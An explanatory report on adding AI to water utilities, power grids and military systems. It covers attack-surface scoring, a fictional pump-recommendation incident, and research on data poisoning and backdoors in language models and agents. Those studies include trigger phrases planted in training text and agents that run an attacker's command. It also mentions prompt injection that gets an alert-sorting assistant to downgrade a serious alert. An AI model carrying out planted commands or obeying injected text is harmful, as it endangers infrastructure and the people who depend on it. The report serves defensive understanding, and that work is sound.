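# AI in defense and critical infrastructure: new points of attack, and the difficulty of telling an attack from a malfunction

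## Control systems, military systems and the AI being built into them

Power companies, water utilities, transport operators and armed forces use computers to control physical equipment, and they are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) to systems that engineers designed without it. Each AI component gives attackers another target. When one produces a harmful result, the people in charge often cannot tell whether it malfunctioned, was attacked, or took an action that nobody ordered.

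The case is a water utility that serves a town of about 60,000 people. Its pumps push treated water into the mains and up to a storage tank on a hill. Every fifteen minutes, an AI system uses tank levels, pipe pressures, a forecast of the town's demand and the price of electricity to recommend which pumps to run and how hard. An operator in the control room accepts or rejects each recommendation. The recommendations have been good for two years, and the operators accept nearly all of them. One night, at 2:50 a.m., the system recommends settings that would raise the pressure in the oldest district to 11 bar, where the utility's engineers rate the mains for 7 bar.

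The operator on duty notices and rejects the recommendation. If it had gone through, old pipes could have burst, hydrants could have lost their supply, and dirty groundwater could have entered through the breaks. By morning the utility needs to know what happened. A pressure sensor may have failed and sent a false low reading, the town's water use may have changed since the model learned its pattern, or someone may have tampered with the system, either to burst the pipes or to find out whether an operator would object. The recommendation looks the same on the screen in every case. If a sensor failed, a technician can replace it. If someone tampered with the system, the intruder may still be inside the network, which would put the operator's other readings in doubt, and every utility with the same software needs a warning.

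### Operational technology

The pumps' control equipment is operational technology (OT), the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves. Engineers distinguish it from information technology (IT), the office computers that handle documents, bills and email.

A sensor on the water main turns pressure into an electrical signal. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer in a cabinet near the pump, reads that signal, runs through a fixed program, sets its outputs and starts again, many times a second. The program might hold the pressure at a target, or setpoint, of 5 bar by speeding the pump up or slowing it down. A separate rule can stop the pump when the pressure passes a limit, whatever the operator has asked for. Supervisory software, known as SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), collects readings from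 all the utility's sites, displays them on the operator's screen, raises alarms and sends new setpoints to the controllers. A database called a historian keeps the readings for later study.

An engineer who wants to know why a controller stopped a pump can open its program and read the rule. Outsiders once had few ways to reach such a controller because it was on its own network. Over the past 30 years, operators have connected these isolated networks to the same kind of network that carries internet traffic, and the process sped up in the past decade (Lee, 2026, *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*). Robert M. Lee runs Dragos, a company that specializes in operational technology (OT) security, so he has a commercial interest in the warnings that follow from this history.

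### The Purdue model

Engineers commonly describe such a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts devices and networks into levels, from the machinery at the bottom to the company's offices at the top. In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from the United States and six other countries, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which uses the model to show where AI can enter a plant. The table condenses the document's list.

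| Level | Equipment | AI uses in the joint guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Field devices | Sensors, and actuators such as motors and valves | Supplying data to train predictive models or to identify significant deviations |
| 1: Local controllers | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models on some modern controllers, for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state |
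| 2: Local supervisory | SCADA, distributed control systems, operator screens | Predictive models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3: Site-wide supervisory | Historians, manufacturing execution systems | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to support operators' decisions |
| 4 and 5: Enterprise and business networks | Corporate IT | Language models and agents that improve workflows; joint analysis of OT and IT data, including threat detection |

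CISA describes these uses as "established and potential," so the table shows where AI is or could be used, but not how much is already in place.

In the fictional utility, a pressure reading begins at level 0. The PLC at level 1 acts on it, the SCADA software at level 2 displays it, and the historian at level 3 stores it. The AI system, also at level 3, takes pressures and tank levels from the historian and the electricity price from the business network (levels 4 and 5). Its recommendation appears on the operator's screen at level 2. If the operator accepts it, the new setpoint goes to the PLC, which changes the speed of the pump at level 0. A bad recommendation can therefore originate at any level of the plant or outside it.

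Real equipment does not always follow the layers. CISA notes that some OT devices now come with AI built in, and that this AI may need an internet connection to work. Such a device low in the hierarchy can connect directly to its manufacturer, bypassing the levels in between.

### Predictive models, language models and agents

"AI" in a plant can refer to several kinds of system, which fail in different ways. A predictive model learns from past data to estimate a number, such as tomorrow's water demand, or a category, such as whether a vibration pattern points to a worn bearing. According to CISA, such models are the typical AI at levels 0 to 3. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, found that power utilities use AI to help forecast demand and decide which equipment to maintain first. King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use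 of AI*, lists facility inspections, outage modeling and customer service as uses.

How much harm a wrong prediction can do depends on what the prediction is used for. CISA gives a hypothetical example of a model meant to detect failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead and cut downtime by a quarter. The risk it names is that the owner replaces equipment too early, which wastes money. If a similar model's output sets the pressure in a water main, a wrong prediction can flood a street.

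Pumps are an attractive place to apply such models. *Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Drinking Water Operations*, a survey of US practice, describes choosing which pumps to run as one of the decisions water operators make every day. Pumping also accounts for most of a distribution network's electricity bill, and nobody knows exactly how much water a town will draw in the next few hours. In *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025) used conventional control mathematics to schedule pumps. Their method combines a linear equation for the water level in the tanks with a bound on how far demand and other disturbances can push the real level away from the predicted one. At each step, the controller plans the pumping over the coming hours so that the levels stay within limits for any disturbance inside the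 bound. On a model of the network in the Danish town of Randers, the method kept to the limits better than standard versions of predictive control at comparable cost.

*WaterAdmin* (2026) instead uses a neural or other learned model to set pumps and valves directly. It trains this optimizer in EPANET, a widely used simulator of water networks, on multi-round episodes with known sequences of demand and operating targets. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps to reduce a loss function that penalizes poor operation. The stated reason for this approach is that simplified equations often differ greatly from how real pipes behave. But the approach also makes faults harder to investigate. In the Danish method, an engineer can look up the pressure or level limit and the equation that applies it, whereas a learned optimizer's behavior is encoded in its parameters, so an engineer has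 to test what it does near a limit.

Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind chatbots, produce text in response to a request. CISA places them mostly at levels 4 and 5, where they may work on data that the utility has exported from its OT network. Developers usually build in some randomness, so an LLM can answer the same question differently each time. LLMs can also produce plausible but false statements, so the agencies conclude that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

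An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through other software instead of only giving answers. Many agents are built around a language model. *WaterAdmin* combines LLM agents, which summarize what is happening in the community, with a learned optimizer that turns the summary into pump and valve settings. This is still research in simulation. In industry, Lee reports that some early adopters are exploring agents in mining and in battery, solar and wind farms. In a survey by the security firm Bridewell, 36 percent of critical infrastructure organizations used AI to automate their response to incidents, according to Computer Weekly's *AI makes debut in Bridewell cyber security in CNI report*.

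The kind of model matters less than whether a person checks its output before it reaches the machinery. The fictional utility's AI only advises. If the utility let it write setpoints directly to the controllers, it would become part of the control loop, the repeating cycle in which a system measures, decides and acts. Lee sees manufacturers and electric grids moving AI from supporting roles into that loop. CISA and its partners urge operators to limit this, because a problem can grow before anyone in the control room notices. Suppliers' advice can conflict with this. Cisco's *2026 State of Industrial AI Report for Utilities* (2026) says that wider use of AI requires a shift from workflows with a human in the loop to "machine-to-machine decisioning". Cisco sells the network equipment that such a shift would need.

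### How much AI is in use

Cisco's report also has the most detailed recent figures for utilities. Of the more than 175 utility decision-makers it surveyed, 17 percent described their use of AI in industrial operations as mature and scaled, 45 percent as broad deployment across several sites, and 23 percent as early deployment in selected areas. The other 15 percent were exploring or running pilots. Utilities seem somewhat in line with industry at large. RCR Wireless (2026) reports that 61 percent of the full survey's more than 1,000 respondents, drawn from 21 sectors, had AI in live operations and 20 percent had mature deployments.

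These numbers are probably too high for the sector as a whole, because Cisco surveyed only firms with annual revenues above $100 million and the respondents graded themselves. Adoption appears lower among water utilities, many of which are small. WaterWorld's *The State of Asset Management in Water & Wastewater* (2026), based on responses from 100 professionals, calls AI adoption in the maintenance of pipes and plant "almost nonexistent". In the American Water Works Association's annual survey, 56 percent expected some benefit from generative AI, while 49 percent had no policy to govern AI use, according to AWWA's *Infrastructure replacement, financing remain top challenges for water industry* (2026). Expecting a benefit does not mean a utility has deployed AI, and the results differ partly because the surveys covered different people and different questions.

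Agents are even harder to count. S&P Global (2026) surveyed IT and business staff at utilities and oil and gas companies, and described the adoption of AI at such firms as "aggressive and wide-ranging". It reported that these firms had invested in agents faster than other industries and gave more weight to uses that need little or no human intervention. But the respondents were not control engineers, and such a survey counts an agent that processes invoices the same as one that switches a breaker. None of these figures shows how many AI systems can change a physical setting without human approval.

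Governments are promoting the use of AI in critical infrastructure but have only begun to take stock of it. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy program that funds AI tools to help manage the grid and support its operators in real time. New York's utility regulator opened an audit of AI at gas, water and electric utilities on September 17, 2026 (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*). Utilities there must now explain twice a year how they use AI and whether each system is classical machine learning or generative, with the first filings due within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). These compulsory filings should be a better guide to how utilities use AI than a vendor's questionnaire.

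### Military counterparts

Armed forces use the same kinds of AI for other purposes. Target recognition software flags objects that may be vehicles or launchers in images from aircraft, satellites and ground sensors. In intelligence analysis, models sort, translate and summarize more intercepted messages and reports than staff could read. Decision support systems combine such material into a picture of the situation and may rank a commander's options. Logistics is closest to the civilian uses, since forecasting demand for fuel and spare parts resembles forecasting demand for water. Models aboard drones can steer, avoid obstacles or continue a task after the radio link fails. In all of these uses, it matters whether the AI advises or acts. An analyst can check a label on an image before anyone relies on it, while a drone out of contact acts on its own classification. Bases also draw power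 and water from civilian networks, so a failure at a town's utility can affect military operations.

### Attacks that use AI and attacks on AI

Public discussion of AI and infrastructure often mixes attacks that use AI with attacks on AI. A criminal who has a language model write a convincing email to a utility's staff is using AI to attack, and the victim may not own any. In an attack on AI, someone interferes with the pump model or its inputs so that its recommendations become wrong, which may not require AI. CISA lists manipulation of a plant's AI data, models and software among the risks of installing AI, and separately expects more AI-enabled attacks on existing IT and OT. One incident can be both. The concern here is AI that is attacked or that fails.

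The night at the water utility raises two questions. The first is how AI enlarges the attack surface, meaning all the places where an outsider can put something into a system, take something out of it or change how it behaves. The second is how anyone can establish whether a harmful failure was an unintended malfunction, a deliberate attack, or an action that an AI agent took without orders or outside inducement.

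In December 2025, by Lee's account, the group behind the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid struck small, scattered energy sources in Poland, including the systems that manage renewable power. Companies are now installing AI to optimize systems of that type. Even without AI, Lee writes, too many organizations cannot determine what happened after an incident in their operational technology, because they never collected the data. An expert Wilden quotes goes further and says most utilities could not establish afterwards what data an AI system had taken in, what it had done and why. The fictional utility has this problem, because its historian has the night's pressure readings but nobody kept a copy of the data that actually reached the AI.

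## What an attack surface is and how AI enlarges it

Engineers developed the idea of an attack surface to compare the security of similar programs without knowing what undiscovered flaws each contained. Michael Howard introduced it informally for the Windows operating system, and *An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) turned it into a calculation. The method is based on the fact that many attacks require sending data into a system or getting data out of it.

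Three kinds of resource make this possible. A method is a function in the software that takes in or sends out data, such as the routine that handles a login. A channel is a connection through which someone can reach the system, such as a network port. An untrusted data item is a stored file or record that both the system and an outsider can use, such as a configuration file. Each resource gets a weight:

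weight = damage potential ÷ effort

Damage potential is the harm an attacker could do through a resource. Effort is the work an attacker must do to get the access rights needed to use that resource. The attack surface is then three totals, one each for methods, channels and data.

Manadhata and colleagues call a plain count of resources "misleading", and their measurement of the Courier mail server shows why. They gave all its files a damage potential of 1, but set effort at 5 for files that required administrator rights and 1 for files open to every user. Dividing damage potential by effort, the 74 entries for administrator files contributed 74 × 1/5 = 14.8 to the total, while the 53 entries for open files contributed 53. A plain count would have ranked the administrator files higher.

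The weights depend on judgment. When the researchers changed the values they assigned to privileges and access rights, the ranking of two file-transfer servers reversed. They scored 350 and 445 with one set of values, and 1,785 and 1,672 with another. *Attack Surface Score for Software Systems* (Rajbhandari, Maharjan and colleagues, 2025) still builds on the same ratio. A high score means that an attacker can probably exploit any flaws in a system with less effort and do more harm, but it does not mean that the system has many flaws.

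### The water utility before and after AI

For a plant, someone has to draw up the list by hand. Suppose the supplier of the fictional utility's pump AI trains the model in its own cloud, on readings the utility sends, and returns an updated model file every few months. The table rates damage from 1 (an outsider learns something) to 5 (an outsider can set the pressure in the mains). It rates effort from 1 (anyone on the internet could do it) to 5 (it takes inside help). The ratings are illustrative guesses.

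| Entry point | Kind | What an outsider could do there | Damage | Effort | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Before AI** | | | | | |
| Vendor remote access | Channel | Log in as the support firm and change controller settings | 5 | 2 | 2.50 |
| Operator workstation | Method | Send setpoints to the pumps | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| Sensor lines | Channel | Feed false pressures to a controller | 3 | 4 | 0.75 |
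| **Added with AI** | | | | | |
| Data export to the cloud | Channel | Copy readings that show how the network runs | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Training-data store | Data | Alter the records from which the model learns | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Model file and its updates | Data | Substitute an altered model | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| Recommendation screen | Method | Change the figures the operator sees | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| The AI's own account | Method | Read whatever the AI may read | 1 | 4 | 0.25 |

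The AI raises the total weight of the entry points by half, from 4.50 to 6.75, with the weights added together here for simplicity. The number of entry points rises from three to eight, which overstates the added exposure. The vendor's remote access alone has a greater weight than all five AI entry points combined, because a stolen password there gives direct control of the pumps, whereas a false recommendation still has to get past the operator.

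That check may be weaker than it looks, since the operators accept nearly everything the AI recommends. If the utility therefore rates the damage from an altered record, model or screen at 3 instead of 2, the AI entries weigh 3.00, more than the vendor's access. So the table is mainly useful for showing which assumption matters, in this case how often an operator would catch a bad recommendation.

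### More connections and software

Part of the growth comes from the ordinary computing an AI system depends on, rather than from machine learning itself. The system needs computers to run on, software to move and prepare data, and often a connection to the supplier. CISA and its partner agencies advise operators to consider these additions before they choose AI, along with the security infrastructure they may need to protect the larger attack surface. The agencies warn that the added complexity can create vulnerabilities, particularly where AI brings "new, remotely accessible, internet-exposed attack paths". Their warning is based on expert judgment, and they give no figures on how many plants have opened such paths.

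The data export in the table weighs only 0.50 because it carries readings out of the utility and nothing back in. If the cloud service instead kept a standing connection into the control network to fetch the readings, an intruder at the supplier might use it to get in. The export would then deserve the same ratings as the vendor's remote access, and the utility's total would rise from 6.75 to 8.75. CISA therefore prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out and the AI has no lasting access to the plant's network. It also suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run on site or without continuous internet access. Some suppliers disclose too little about functions that make outside connections, so a plant may have an entry point missing from its own list.

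The exported readings are also worth stealing. A pressure reading normally matters little a day later, but CISA notes that a model trained on such readings may retain them in statistical form for much longer. A thief can also use operational data that a company has gathered in one place to plan an attack with a particular physical effect, so a damage rating of 1 for the export may be too low.

### Behavior learned from data

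In a conventional controller, data and program are separate. A false pressure reading can make the program speed up a pump at the wrong moment, but it cannot change the rule that links pressure to speed. Changing that rule requires permission to edit the program. In a learned model, the rule comes from training data, so someone who can change that data may be able to change the rule without editing any code.

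In *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems*, Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf (2026) regard the ways an attacker can change a system's behavior as the main security difference between AI and other software. Explicit instructions mostly determine what traditional software does, and attackers usually have to gain control of a file, an account or a process to change it. Attackers can also influence a learned model through the training records, sensor readings or documents it is meant to accept, even if the servers and passwords remain secure.

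This makes things the utility already had more important. Before the AI was installed, last year's pressure readings in the historian were an archive that engineers might consult. A mistake in them did no immediate harm, so the utility could reasonably let many employees and contractors edit them. Once a model learns from the archive, anyone allowed to edit it can also influence the pumps. Tampering with it takes no more effort than before but can do more damage, even though nobody has added a new connection. The sensor lines matter more too, because a false reading that used to mislead one controller can now also affect the recommendation for every pump in town.

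The main techniques for attacking AI systems include data poisoning (tampering with training data), backdoors (hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) and adversarial inputs (inputs altered to make a model produce wrong outputs). Language models are also vulnerable to prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in material it was only supposed to read. All of these techniques work because the system's behavior comes from data.

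### More authority in one component

The attack surface can also grow without a new entry point. If the utility allows the AI to send setpoints directly to the controllers, the table still has eight rows, but an outsider who alters the training data or the model, or takes over the AI's account, can now set the pressure in the mains without an operator's consent. Those three entries each deserve a 5 for damage, which raises their weights to 1.25 each and the utility's total from 6.75 to 9.25.

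Plants have traditionally divided authority among a controller for each pump, an operator who approves setpoints, and an engineer who changes programs. An AI that schedules every pump takes over part of each job, so one altered component can affect the whole network at once. CISA notes that automated decisions tie actions more tightly together, which raises the risk that one failure sets off others. The utility can limit this risk by programming the controllers to reject any setpoint above 7 bar. The AI would still control ordinary pumping, and a corrupted model could waste electricity or drain a tank, but it could not set a pressure high enough to burst the old mains.

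The three forms of growth require different precautions. A firewall can protect a new connection, but it does not help against a false record that arrives through an approved connection. Stricter control of the training data does not fix an AI account that has too many permissions.

### Wrong outputs and compromised systems

Allahbakhsh and colleagues argue that not every strange output is a sign of an attack, even if outsiders can change a model's behavior without breaking in. Their subject is penetration testing, in which an owner hires people to attack a system and report how far they get. Testers have usually counted it as success when they gained unauthorized access or control. The researchers would also count getting an AI system to defeat its own purpose. In their main example, an assistant that sorts security alerts reads a planted text and downgrades a serious alert, although no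 attacker has stolen a password or entered a server.

A model error counts as a penetration only if it meets four conditions. An adversary must have had a feasible path to causing it. The testers must have a threat model, a description of who the adversary is and what they can reach. The AI must govern an observable behavior, and that behavior must violate an operational objective, meaning something the system exists to achieve.

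The AI's 2:50 a.m. recommendation of 11 bar is clearly an observable behavior. Whether it violated an objective depends on how the utility words the objective. The recommendation violated "Give operators safe advice" but not "Keep the mains below 7 bar", since the operator rejected it. The utility has not been able to establish the other two conditions. The table lists several paths an adversary might have used, but this is not evidence that anyone used them.

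Penetration testers do not have this problem, since they know what they did to the system. But a single bad output may not show that their attack worked, because some models respond differently between runs and depend heavily on context. Allahbakhsh and colleagues want reports to state how often an attack works and under what conditions. If a tester's false readings produce a dangerous recommendation in 30 of 100 trials, and normal readings do so in 1 of 100, the interference has a measurable effect. The utility has only one night's events and no controlled trials to compare them with.

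### Old weaknesses at the controllers

The entry point with the highest weight in the table predates AI, and recent events support that ranking. On August 19, 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and three other federal agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, a widely used family of PLCs. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) describes intruders who look for controllers that are reachable from the internet and run outdated software or have default or weak passwords. The sectors most affected include energy, water, chemicals and manufacturing, and defense contractors use the same equipment. The agencies believe the intruders are studying their targets and preparing to disrupt them later.

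Only the attackers use AI in this campaign. They use it to write scripts that look like legitimate monitoring tools. TechCentral.ie reports that, according to Siemens, the advisory contains no new vulnerabilities. The agencies did not name the intruders. *NSA, FBI warns of hackers using AI-generated tools* (Greig, 2026) adds that two weeks earlier dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions aimed at PLCs, allegedly by Iranian actors.

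One could conclude that the attention to AI's attack surface is misplaced. Benny Czarny, who runs the security company OPSWAT, draws a similar lesson in Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026), where his priority is to stop giving attackers any path to the critical system. This seems right as advice on what to fix first, because an attacker who can change a controller's settings doesn't need to deceive a model that only recommends them.

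A plant can install AI without becoming more exposed overall. If the fictional utility closed the vendor's remote access when it installed the AI, its weighted total would be 4.25 rather than 6.75. That is slightly below the 4.50 it had before the AI, even though it would have seven entry points instead of three. With the higher damage ratings that allow for trusting operators, however, the total would be 5.00, and the utility would be more exposed than before.

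The objection is less convincing if it means that AI adds no risk. The agencies warn that owners who rely on outside service firms may not realize their controllers are exposed. In Greig's report, Brian Proctor, who runs a company that tests the security of industrial systems, attributes most unnoticed exposure to third-party vendors. An AI supplier with a standing connection to the plant is another such vendor. An intruder who controls a PLC can also falsify the readings it passes on, so an old weakness can become a way to attack a new model that uses those readings. The advisory describes no attacks on AI, but that is weak evidence that such attacks are impractical, because few plants are known to let AI control equipment and attackers have had easier targets.

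The agencies write that attackers' use of AI greatly reduces the expertise and time needed to develop working attack scripts. This makes every weakness in the plant easier to exploit, including those unrelated to the utility's own AI. Manadhata and colleagues' score would not change, because they measure effort by access rights and make no assumptions about the attacker's skill.

### Finding and fixing flaws

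AI can also help defenders by finding flaws before attackers do or by proving that certain flaws are absent. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program has a stated property, with a computer checking each step. It used to take experts years, which made it impractical for most software. In October 2026, the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's language model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, the shared components that programmers use to build larger programs. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the work also uncovered bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

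The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they crash. A proof covers every input within its scope, not just those tested. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that the proofs apply to the compiled code, the form a processor runs. This matters for security because some memory errors let an attacker take over the program.

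EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the guarantees for the "123 verified libraries" cover only 239 test entry points, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes, and a model of a computer with a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system. Within those limits, the programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Most ordinary servers and office computers use x86 processors, which are harder to model, but verification is starting to extend to them. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents a machine-checked proof covering a complete x86 program running under Linux, which the security firm Zellic believes is the first of its kind.

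A more lasting limit is that someone has to state what the program should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a checked proof covers only its model of the program and its specification, and that writing these has become the bottleneck as proofs get easier to produce. The point holds even though they work for a company that sells verification. If the utility's pump software recommends 11 bar and then exits normally, it has satisfied a guarantee against crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with a related problem in conventional software. Logic bugs violate rules that developers often leave implicit, and they seldom cause the failures that automated tools look for. In the test it describes, simple ways of using language models worked best for finding these bugs. A pressure limit is easy to write down,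 but it is much harder to specify the right pumping schedule for every combination of weather, demand and electricity price.

Repairs also lag behind discoveries. By May 22, 2026, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities in open-source software and knew of 97 patches (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By November 2, it had reported 5,087 in 680 projects and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch doubled, from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to about 4,460. Some of these may be false alarms, since 3,225 of the reports went to the software's maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says the main constraint is people's capacity to check reports and to design and deploy patches.

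One of the published flaws is in open62541, free software for a protocol that industrial equipment uses to exchange data. A patch helps a plant only after someone installs it, and the Siemens campaign relies partly on known vulnerabilities that owners have not fixed. Using AI to find flaws could therefore benefit well-maintained plants first and leave those that patch slowly with more publicly known weaknesses.

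Repairs do not shrink the attack surface as Manadhata and colleagues measure it, because their score ignores code quality. A network port still counts even if the software behind it has no flaws. Repairs do make the port harder to exploit, which offsets some of the risk from added connections and software. They do much less to reduce the risk from the other two forms of growth. Someone with permission to edit the utility's training records can alter them through a database that works as its programmers intended, and an AI account with permission to set pump pressures keeps that permission however well its software is written.

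## Attacks through training data, model files and sensor inputs

An attacker who wanted the fictional utility's AI to recommend 11 bar could have tampered with its training records months earlier, swapped the model file at the last update, or falsified the readings that reached it that night. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sorts such attacks by when they happen in the model's life cycle, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

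An attacker may want to make the system useless (an availability attack), make it give wrong answers that suit the attacker (integrity), or learn about the model or its data (privacy). For systems that generate text or images, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, getting around the developer's restrictions on use. A planted recommendation of 11 bar would be an integrity attack. An attack is called "white-box" if the attacker knows everything about the model, and "black-box" if the attacker can at most submit inputs and look at the answers.

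The table applies this approach to the pump model.

| Stage | What an attacker could change | Access needed | What the operator would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Stored readings from which the model will learn | Permission to edit the historian, or control of a sensor | Perhaps some odd readings, weeks before any harm |
| Training | Labels, training code or the model's parameters | An account at the supplier or one of its contractors | A new model that passes its tests |
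| Delivery and updates | The model file or a software library | The supplier's systems or a public download site | An ordinary update notice |
| Daily use | Readings on their way to the model | A sensor, its line or the historian | Plausible readings and a wrong recommendation |

The taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks that exploit how models learn from data, leaving out ordinary computer intrusions and accidental errors. An investigator can use it to list attacks that might explain the night's events, but not to determine whether an attack occurred.

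### Poisoned training data

One simple way to poison training data is to attach wrong labels. If someone labels a leak detector's records of burst pipes as normal nights, the detector learns to ignore bursts. Spoiling a whole model this way may require a large share of false records, and the owner will usually notice the drop in accuracy in routine tests. Targeted poisoning changes the model's answers only in a few cases chosen by the attacker, so average accuracy may barely change. Vassilev and colleagues call such attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against".

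Routine retraining can give an attacker a chance to corrupt a model. A model loses accuracy as conditions change from those in its training data, which engineers call drift, so owners retrain it on recent readings. Researchers have proposed an attack that exploits this retraining in detectors that monitor industrial control systems for intruders. While the owner collects new training data, the attacker imitates the signals that a corrupted sensor would send. The detector learns to treat them as normal and raises no alarm during the real attack. The regular updates to the fictional utility's model give an attacker the same opportunity.

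It is hard to predict how much harm a given dose of poison does. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison that lowers a language model's general quality. They found that the loss of quality, Δ, roughly follows a power law in the poisoned fraction of the data, ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

C and a are constants for a given model at a given point in training. The paper proves that a should equal 2 in a wide class of smooth models. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a smooth valley of error. Poison moves it away from the bottom by a distance proportional to ε, and near the bottom the error rises with the square of that distance. Cutting the poison to a hundredth would then cut the damage to a ten-thousandth.

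The language models trained for the paper did not follow this rule, since their exponents were not whole numbers. The paper explains this with a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the useful information. With a moderate share of extremes, the exponent in this model can be as low as 0.6, which means that a hundredfold cut in poison reduces the damage only about sixteenfold. Clipping extreme values limits the damage from poison but also discards real information. A water utility would face the same trade-off, because its most extreme readings come from fires, hard frosts and burst mains.

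Mixing in more clean data may not help either. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes cases in which diluting poisoned data strengthened its effect during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a finished model to a particular job. The experiments used small models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls. The effect can also occur without an attacker.

### Backdoors

Poisoned data can also plant a backdoor, which stays hidden until its trigger appears. In a 2017 demonstration, researchers added a small yellow square to some training pictures of stop signs and labeled them as speed limit signs. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reproduces the result, in which the model mistakes a stop sign with the square on it for a speed limit sign. In text, a trigger can be a word, a sentence or a writing style, according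 to *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026). In a pump model, the trigger might be an unusual combination of tank levels.

An attacker who poisons data to plant a backdoor needs access to the training data and, later, to the model's inputs, where the trigger must appear. Until then the model appears to work, and ordinary tests do not reveal the backdoor because the test data lacks the trigger. Defenders can look for training examples that differ from the rest, try to reconstruct the trigger, or examine the trained model. Vassilev and colleagues note that most of these methods were designed for image classifiers with a fixed trigger. There is also a proof that some backdoors are undetectable.

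*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) is the best-known measurement of how much poisoned data it takes to plant a backdoor. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained a trigger phrase followed by gibberish, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

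The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison. The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

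The planted behavior was harmless and simple. Souly and colleagues did not test whether it survives the further training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German slowly weakened as clean training continued. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that Souly and colleagues' result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something as complex as stealing data.

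The study shows even less about industrial models. A pump model learns from numbers recorded at the plant, so an outsider cannot poison it by publishing text on the web. Two years of readings at fifteen-minute intervals come to about 70,000 records. Of these, 250 false records would be 0.36 percent, more than 2,000 times the share in the training data of the largest language models. The number needed to corrupt a pump model could be higher or lower than 250, depending on the model and the attacker's goal. The finding is more relevant to the language models that utilities are starting to use in their offices, since developers train those on text from the web.

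### Follow-up studies in 2026

Poisoned text on a web page does no harm unless it reaches the training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimated how often text in public web comments would reach it. About 3.4 percent of the sampled pages had comment sections, text extraction kept 72 percent of the comments, and 5.5 percent of those passed the filters that developers apply. The chance of success is therefore about 0.13 percent per page, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned documents in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting. Online advertisements did not work as a route because their content does not appear in the text that crawlers save.

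In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more dangerous behavior, issuing an attacker's command, survives later training. They poisoned only the first stage of training and used clean data for every later stage to produce agents that run commands on a computer. The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request. When 0.1 percent of the text was poisoned (roughly 500,000 documents), the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7 percent of the test requests. It performed as well as an unpoisoned agent on normal work.

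When Hu and colleagues sharply cut the number of poisoned documents, to 2,500, the attack's success rate fell from 20 percent to 1.4 percent in a series of single runs with a rare string of characters as the trigger. Even 2,500 is ten times the 250 documents in the study by Souly and colleagues, so that lower figure probably should not be applied to complex behavior.

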